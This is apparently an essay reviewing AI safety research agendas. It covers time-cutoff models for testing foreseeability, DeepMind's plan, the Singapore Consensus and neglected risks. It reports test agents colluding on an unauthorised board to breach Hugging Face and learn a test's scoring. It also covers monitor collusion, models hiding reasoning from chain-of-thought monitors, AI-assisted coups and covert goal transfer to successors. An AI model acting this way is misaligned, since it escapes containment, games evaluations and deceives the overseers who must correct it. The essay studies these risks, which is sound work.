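Here *w* is the share of the outcome that has leaked into the forecast. If the score is the squared error (*P* − *Y*)², the leak removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of it. Suppose an honest judge in 2016 would have given a problem a 20 per cent chance of becoming important, and it did. With *w* at one half, the forecast rises to 60 per cent and the squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.16, which is three quarters of the false improvement a full leak would produce. On this model, the distortion is largest for outcomes that surprised people at the time and that later text covers heavily, such as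 the rise of chatbots.

Some models really have never seen later text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of chat models with a cutoff at the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. The 2015 version is the right one for *Concrete Problems*, because the 2016 version's training data runs six months past that paper. None of the versions could name a future president, which suggests that little later text leaked into their training data. But the models are too weak to be trusted to weigh Bostrom's argument. When asked who became president in 2009, the 2015 and 2016 versions both answered "George W.", although Barack Obama had been in office for years by then.

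The chat format is also a problem. GPT-3 wrote 67,136 of these models' training examples, and a later OpenAI model screened them for recent knowledge. The screening may remove every fact from after the cutoff, but the examples still teach the models to act as an assistant that follows typed requests, a product hardly anyone expected in 2016. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of nineteenth-century Polish, describes TiMaGPT, an older family of English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Those models avoid this problem because they only continue text, but they are very small.

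Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, offer a more modest tool that may be more useful. Their models turn a document into a list of numbers, so that documents on related subjects end up close together. There is one model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained only on papers, patents and web pages from its own time. The 2015 model could measure whether papers on conversational programs were closer to papers on database attacks than most pairs of topics were to each other. That would help to decide whether combining the two topics was a short step, though it can't establish whether anything was foreseeable. Gebhart and Funk also closed off some less obvious leaks of later knowledge. A model trained on later citations would place two subjects close together because people connected them afterwards, and even the way a model splits words into pieces can reflect terms that became common only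 later.

Any such test needs a baseline other than pure chance. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models a date and asked whether the American economy had grown by more than 2 per cent in that quarter. They measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen "yes" quarter above a randomly chosen "no" quarter, which guessing would achieve half the time. A model that could not have seen most of the answers still scored 64 per cent, because it associated some dates and eras with growth. The paper therefore compares modern models with such models on the same questions. A 2015 model might likewise rate the important warnings higher for an irrelevant reason, such as their style. The paper's smallest comparisons, with 16 to 20 questions each, had uncertainty ranges at least 61 percentage points wide, so a test with forty warnings would probably be inconclusive.

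Larger models with early cutoffs are possible, but so far researchers have mostly built them to study the more distant past. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text published before 1931, and measures how improbable descriptions of later events are according to the model. That method would suit the warnings of 2016, as long as the descriptions avoided words that were not yet in use. In *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests on representing the past, talkie was the best at recognising authentic period text by the probability it assigned to the wording. On knowledge questions, its chat version scored 22.6, against 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash.

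According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as doubtful and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways, though many people in 1930 feared another war. A model like this reproduces what the writing of its time made likely, which can fall well short of what a careful person could have worked out. If a model with a 2015 cutoff ranked the warning about watched systems near the top of a long and fair list, that would be good evidence that the problem was foreseeable. A ranking near the bottom might only mean that the model hadn't understood the warning.

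## What present agendas may be missing

Hindsight can't distort a judgement of today's agendas, because nobody knows yet which of their gaps will matter. A reviewer can still ask what people had argued in print before an agenda appeared, what it sets aside and why, and which of its plans depend on current AI methods. The answers identify possible omissions, but they can't show that leaving any of them out was a mistake.

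### What the main documents cover

Google DeepMind's plan is the most explicit about its assumptions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its example is a system at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Harm counts as severe only if it is bad enough to "significantly harm humanity". A fatal self-driving car crash doesn't qualify, because fatal crashes are already common with human drivers.

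They divide the risks into four areas. Misuse means that a user sets out to do harm, and misalignment means that the AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. A mistake is harm the AI causes without realising it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm.

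The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already works well against them. They leave out structural risks because each needs its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a developer is poorly placed to provide. They also list five assumptions and explain what each means for their plan.

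| Assumption | What it means for the plan |
|---|---|
| Today's methods stay dominant for the foreseeable future | Safety measures should fit the way developers train models now |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | AI systems have to help people supervise other AI systems |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Developers must be able to put the measures in place quickly |
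| AI may speed up AI research, including research on itself | AI may have to do more of the safety work too |
| Ability will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow steadily | Some risks can wait until they are closer |

In 2020 the first author, Rohin Shah, defended concentrating on whichever approach to AI was working best. The first assumption is much the same reasoning applied to a company's plans.

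*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 article with Dewey, helped plan it, and it uses the same two questions as that article: did I build the right system, and did I build it right? It covers only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI such as language models, and excludes policy research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), dated July and based on a second meeting in May, keeps those limits but adds a fourth main heading, societal resilience, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

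Both editions borrow definitions from the International AI Safety Report, a survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A new edition of the survey came out in February 2026. Its main purpose is to summarise what researchers know, so it isn't an agenda in the sense used here. But it gave the agendas a name for a difficulty they share, the "evidence dilemma". Acting early against a risk may be useless or even harmful, while waiting for proof may leave no time to act.

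The Singapore documents cover six of the seven problems that were missing in 2014–2016, including tests for dangerous abilities, attacks through hidden instructions and safety training that outsiders can undo. The seventh, the moral status of AI, is still almost absent. The 2025 edition mentions only that society may have to adapt as AI systems come to act as autonomous entities and are perhaps recognised as such.

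### Warnings already in print

In February 2025 Lewis Hammond and many co-authors published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact. It distinguishes conflict, failure to coordinate, and collusion, in which agents cooperate against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve. Testing agents one at a time can miss all three, because an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well among others.

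Shah and colleagues, writing two months later, classed most of this under structural risks and left it out. They discuss collusion in one setting, where an AI that monitors another AI decides not to report it. The 2025 Singapore Consensus has a paragraph on the subject that cites Hammond. Its example is a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may not be safe among other self-driving cars. The Consensus calls for theory, simulation and field tests, and warns that such failures are hard to reproduce in a laboratory.

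The 2026 edition gives the subject its own section. It notes that developers don't currently train language-model agents to deal with competing or hostile agents, and that the leading systems don't yet use solutions from older research on groups of simple agents. Elsewhere, it describes the risks from agents that meet on the open web as "poorly understood".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, was also in print. It points out that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI does more and more of what people do, that need shrinks, and institutions may slowly stop responding to human interests. This could happen without any AI rebelling or deceiving anyone. Each step may look sensible, since a company that keeps its human staff could lose out to one that replaces them with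 AI.

Shah and colleagues name gradual disempowerment, cite Kulveit's paper and explicitly exclude the problem because they consider it structural. The 2025 Singapore Consensus covers it in half a sentence, saying that loss of control includes "passively ceding control". The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives it a short paragraph, which recommends trying to understand the process and having informed conversations about it, but doesn't offer researchers an experiment to run or a quantity to measure.

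The third candidate is the use of AI to seize power, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. A leader with AI systems that can do their work would need far fewer people. Davidson and his co-authors worry especially about AI systems loyal to one person, loyalties secretly trained into a widely used system, and a small group with sole access to the strongest systems.

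DeepMind's four areas have no obvious place for a case in which the head of an AI company orders the company's own system to help him take power, and it obeys. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, but here the developer intends the harm. The system isn't misaligned, because it does what its developer wants, and it hasn't made a mistake. The risk isn't structural by their definition, since changing one person's behaviour would have prevented it. They do say that their four areas aren't exhaustive, and they can't be blamed for not answering *AI-Enabled Coups*, which appeared slightly later than their paper. But as far as the paper shows, nobody chose to leave this case out. It is missing because of how the areas are defined, and a reader who goes through them may not notice.

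All three warnings have clear arguments behind them, but so did Bostrom's forecast of a rapid takeover, and all three could still turn out to be false alarms. Some can be tested sooner than others. Researchers can put a hundred agents in a simulated market this year and watch for collusion. The loss of human influence over institutions might take decades and would be hard to distinguish from other political change. By the standard used for *Concrete Problems*, thin coverage of interacting agents is the hardest of the three gaps to excuse.

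### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the test involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

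Hammond's report had described the general risk seventeen months earlier, and one agenda, the 2025 Singapore Consensus, already listed failures among interacting agents as a research problem. (The 2026 edition is dated July, so it is safer not to count it as predating the incident, although the meeting behind it took place in May.) The general category of incident was therefore foreseeable.

The particular form of the incident is harder to find in the 2025 document. Its paragraph on communication between agents treats communication mainly as a remedy, recommending research on how agents can communicate and cooperate to avoid risks. In the incident, communication was part of the danger. A separate paragraph covers containment, which means securing risky systems against threats from inside and outside. Somebody who combined the two paragraphs might have asked whether agents in separate containers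 could find a way to communicate. In 2025 that was one of a great many possible combinations of the document's dozens of topics. It looks like a short step now because knowing about the incident makes those two paragraphs stand out, much as news of a British victory made Fischhoff's students notice the officers' caution.

It is also unclear how much the number of agents contributed to the incident. One sufficiently capable agent might have broken out alone, in which case better containment was the missing safeguard. If all the agents ran on the same model, better training of that model might have prevented the incident, and Shah and colleagues would then class it as misalignment, which they do cover. Having many agents adds the chance that one agent's discovery reaches hundreds of others. Researchers could have tested this in 2025 with harmless tasks, by giving one agent a useful secret and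 counting how many others learned it.

### Harms left to other people

Discrimination, lost jobs and damage to democratic debate are mostly outside DeepMind's plan, because some are structural and others happen too regularly to count as severe. The plan gives these reasons openly and calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work it describes. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research but includes studies of AI's effects on work, inequality and privacy. Both improve on the footnote about abuse in *Concrete Problems*, but they also leave open whether anyone else is doing the excluded work and whether the two groups learn from each other.

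*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences, up to July 2025. A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field and how much it combined the concerns of both.

| How the paper treats the other field | Papers |
|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 95.4% |
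| Acknowledges it but keeps to a separate agenda | 72 papers |
| Looks for shared problems while facing disagreements | 59 papers |
| Attacks it | 32 papers |

The first figure is less bad than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets the lowest score for engagement if it never mentions the other field. A paper on making image classifiers more reliable has no particular reason to discuss the ethics literature. The result does show that open hostility is rare in research papers, though not necessarily on social media.

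They also compared what the two fields study. Ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and on harms that have already happened, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate harm from future AI abilities. Both worry about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance. So researchers do work on the harms that DeepMind's authors leave to others. Problems that match neither field's usual focus are more likely to be missed. Gradual disempowerment is one, because it concerns institutions and power, like much of the ethics literature, but lies largely in the future.

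To find safety research, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew on laboratories and authors named in earlier surveys, including *Concrete Problems*. The 2016 list therefore had a small influence on what counts as safety research in 2026, which will tend to make the field look as separate as the list made it look.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The links between the fields depend on few people and papers. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the map raised the share of collaborations within the same field to 90.7 per cent.

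However, they sorted papers by keywords, and 51 per cent of the authors in the map had used both vocabularies, which is hard to reconcile with two closed communities. Co-authorship also misses some of the contact between them, because people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

Together, the two studies suggest that an author who leaves a harm to "others" in 2026 can't assume that those others will hear about it, or that their results will reach the people who build the systems. It would be more convincing to name a particular group and cite its recent work. Neither study measured whether problems are going unsolved.

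### Plans that depend on today's methods

Shah and colleagues consider two ways their first assumption could fail. If progress with current methods stalls, much of their plan becomes irrelevant, but so does much of the danger. If another approach replaces current methods, they would have to "fundamentally reconsider". They think a replacement is unlikely in the near future because current methods have most of the experts and money, continued success gives investors little reason to back a rival, and no mature rival shows similar promise.

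Someone could have made much the same case for deep RL in June 2016, when AlphaGo had just won and the best conversational program gave short, vague answers. Yet Shah and colleagues would not count the rise of language models as a change of paradigm. They define the current paradigm by growing computing power and data, learning and search, and more efficient algorithms, and their examples include both language models and AlphaGo. On that definition, their assumption held throughout the decade, but an author who relied on it in 2016 would still have missed attacks through natural-language instructions. New problems can therefore come from a much smaller change than the one they are watching for.

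Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a larger change, from language models to systems that work more like a human brain. In essays published in June 2025, he argued that language models owe most of their abilities, and much of their tolerable behaviour, to imitating what people write. He thinks the really dangerous systems will instead learn continually from experience and choose actions for their consequences. Techniques for drawing good behaviour out of an imitator would then be of little use. Byrnes also expects the new approach to look unimportant until shortly before it becomes powerful. If he is right about that, the absence of a mature rival to language models is not reassuring, because researchers would see no such rival yet whether or not one was coming.

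An agenda can't cover every possible kind of AI, and Byrnes may be wrong about which kind comes next. But authors can check which parts of their plan would still apply to a different kind. Reading the system's thoughts might not work for a brain-like AI. Restricting what it can reach, watching what it does and keeping it in a closed environment would all still make sense, though a more capable system might defeat these measures.

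Today's models often reason in writing before they answer, and much current safety work depends on reading this "chain of thought". In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several companies and institutes argued that monitoring this text is a rare but fragile opportunity. For a hard enough task, a model of the current design has to use the text as working memory, so a plan to do harm would probably show up in it. But further training with rewards could make the text less readable, training that penalises suspicious reasoning could teach models to hide it, and new designs might reason in lists of numbers that no person can read.

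The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable among the priorities for preventing loss of control. It acknowledges that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. Shah and colleagues also include readable reasoning among their safer designs, as one of many measures.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives a reason to worry about the dependence on models' written reasoning. He thinks current models are fairly well aligned and the misbehaviour found so far has been the easy kind, which researchers could spot partly because the models wrote their bad reasons down. He expects written reasoning to reveal a model's intentions when the model needs to write them out, but thinks it could do so in general only through "an accident of generalization". He would prefer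 to train models to report their own goals and knowledge honestly, and to develop ways of inspecting their internals.

It makes sense to use readable reasoning while it lasts, and neither agenda relies on it alone. The more likely omission is a fallback. Shah and colleagues mention three long-term research directions that could help beyond current methods: agent foundations (the kind of theory MIRI set out in 2014), a science of deep learning, and mathematical proofs about programs. They recommend these to others in a single sentence. The 2025 Singapore Consensus had a paragraph on agent foundations and on corrigibility in its section on controlling very powerful systems. The 2026 version of that section has neither, and the summary of changes doesn't mention their removal.

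### Risks deferred until later

Much of DeepMind's plan depends on the assumption that AI ability grows without sudden jumps. This assumption lets Shah and colleagues put off dealing with risks they can't yet foresee, because they expect to notice each one before it becomes serious.

One of the postponed risks is goal drift. A system that learns new concepts while it works might come to understand its goals differently, and its earlier safety training might no longer apply. Shah and colleagues thought this was unlikely because models were still poor at learning on the job. Their evidence included ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. They described it as designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, and wrote that it was important to keep monitoring how well models learn on the job.

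In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 per cent on the original version. This removes one piece of the evidence for waiting, though it doesn't show that goal drift has become likely, since a model may get good at puzzles without being able to rethink its goals. Readers can tell that this evidence has gone because Shah and colleagues wrote down what they were relying on. *Concrete Problems* gave no evidence for its remark that systems which only make recommendations can usually do little harm, so readers can't check whether the basis for it still holds.

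People disagree about whether gradual progress gives enough warning. A reader who replied to Hubinger argued that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do after a bridge collapses. The reader added that each model needs to supervise only a slightly better one. Hubinger answered that smooth progress can still be exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening, and that companies will use each model to help build its successor. A misaligned model could quietly pass its goals on to its successor without seizing power, and the developers might learn nothing from the failure because they wouldn't know it had happened.

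Postponing work on a problem is safe if the first bad cases are small and visible, as they were with flattery in April 2025, when users complained within days. It's much less safe for sabotage of safety research, because people would fail to notice the early cases.

### How another field checked its own list

In 2009, conservation biologist William Sutherland of Cambridge and colleagues carried out a "horizon scan", a systematic search for little-known developments that might come to matter for wildlife, and chose 15. In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland and colleagues assessed what had become of each. AI safety researchers have not yet done this kind of scan and follow-up.

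Three of the 15 seemed to have had the greatest effects: microplastics, lab-grown meat, and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data. The others included silver nanoparticles in waste water and volcanic eruptions at high latitudes, which are still little known outside the field.

If one neglected issue in five becomes prominent within a decade, someone who names five candidates today should expect one of them to do so. If the candidates are independent, there is also a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that none will. These estimates are very rough. Any list of 15 has a top three, so the fraction is not strictly a success rate, and some of the other 12 issues also grew in importance. The fraction also comes from conservation, where the subject changes more slowly than in AI.

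The biologists kept the whole list, including the false alarms, which is the more useful lesson. The 2025 Singapore Consensus includes horizon scanning among the techniques that other fields use but AI risk assessors have hardly adopted.

Reviewing an old agenda item by item can't reveal what it left out. To find omissions, reviewers have to start from today's problems and check whether the agenda included them, which risks hindsight bias.

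### What authors can do about problems nobody has named

Interacting agents, gradual disempowerment and AI-assisted coups are candidates for what present agendas are missing because somebody has already written about them. Such a list can't include problems that nobody has thought of. In 2016, a diligent search for neglected warnings would have found misuse, but probably not the problem that safety training can be removed. Ngo would add that today's concepts may keep us from seeing some problems. A list of candidates therefore doesn't show how many unseen problems remain, and a long one can falsely suggest that the search is complete.

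Authors can't list what they haven't imagined, but they can make it easier for others to notice when their agenda has gone out of date. The simplest way is to state each assumption together with an observation that would count against it. Shah and colleagues state their assumptions well but only occasionally say what would count against them, as they do for learning on the job. For the assumption that current methods will continue, the observation should be something smaller than a complete change of paradigm. For example, authors could promise to revise their plan if leading models stop reasoning in readable text, or if long tasks in the outside world come to make up most of a model's training.

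Authors can also keep a list of the problems they considered and rejected, with a reason for each. If Amodei and colleagues had done this in 2016, one entry might have read: "We left out abuse because our readers have no special knowledge of criminals. We know of no group working on it. We should reconsider if a company begins to offer a general-purpose model to the public." When OpenAI began to offer outside developers access to GPT-3 in 2020, a reader of that entry would have known to reconsider abuse.

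A published list of rejected problems would also help later judges see which problems had never occurred to the authors. Dated drafts and reviewers' comments could serve the same purpose if they were archived and opened after ten years, and they would supply the material for a retrodiction tournament. This would take little effort, but critics could attack a list of rejected problems, so authors may prefer not to publish one.

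Reasons are easier to check when they come with probabilities. At the start of 2024, Hubinger gave a presentation on three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned model, and estimated the chance that each would prove catastrophic. His estimates were 5 to 10 per cent for training on text alone, 10 to 15 per cent for rewards that bring out a bad character the model has learned to imitate, and 20 to 25 per cent for rewards on long tasks in the real world. Almost two years later, he lowered the first estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent and wrote that the third risk had hardly been tested, because developers had done little training of that kind. His estimates may be wrong, but readers can see how and why his views changed.

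Finally, an agenda needs a review date. Ten years suited conservation but would be far too long here, since GPT-3 came out only four years after *Concrete Problems*. The Singapore group revised its document after about a year and improved its coverage of interacting agents and societal resilience. But the revision also dropped corrigibility from the section on powerful systems without explanation. Readers can't tell whether the writers had given up on the idea, thought it belonged elsewhere or needed the space. The revision could have included a line explaining each removal. It would also help if some of the reviewers had not written the original.
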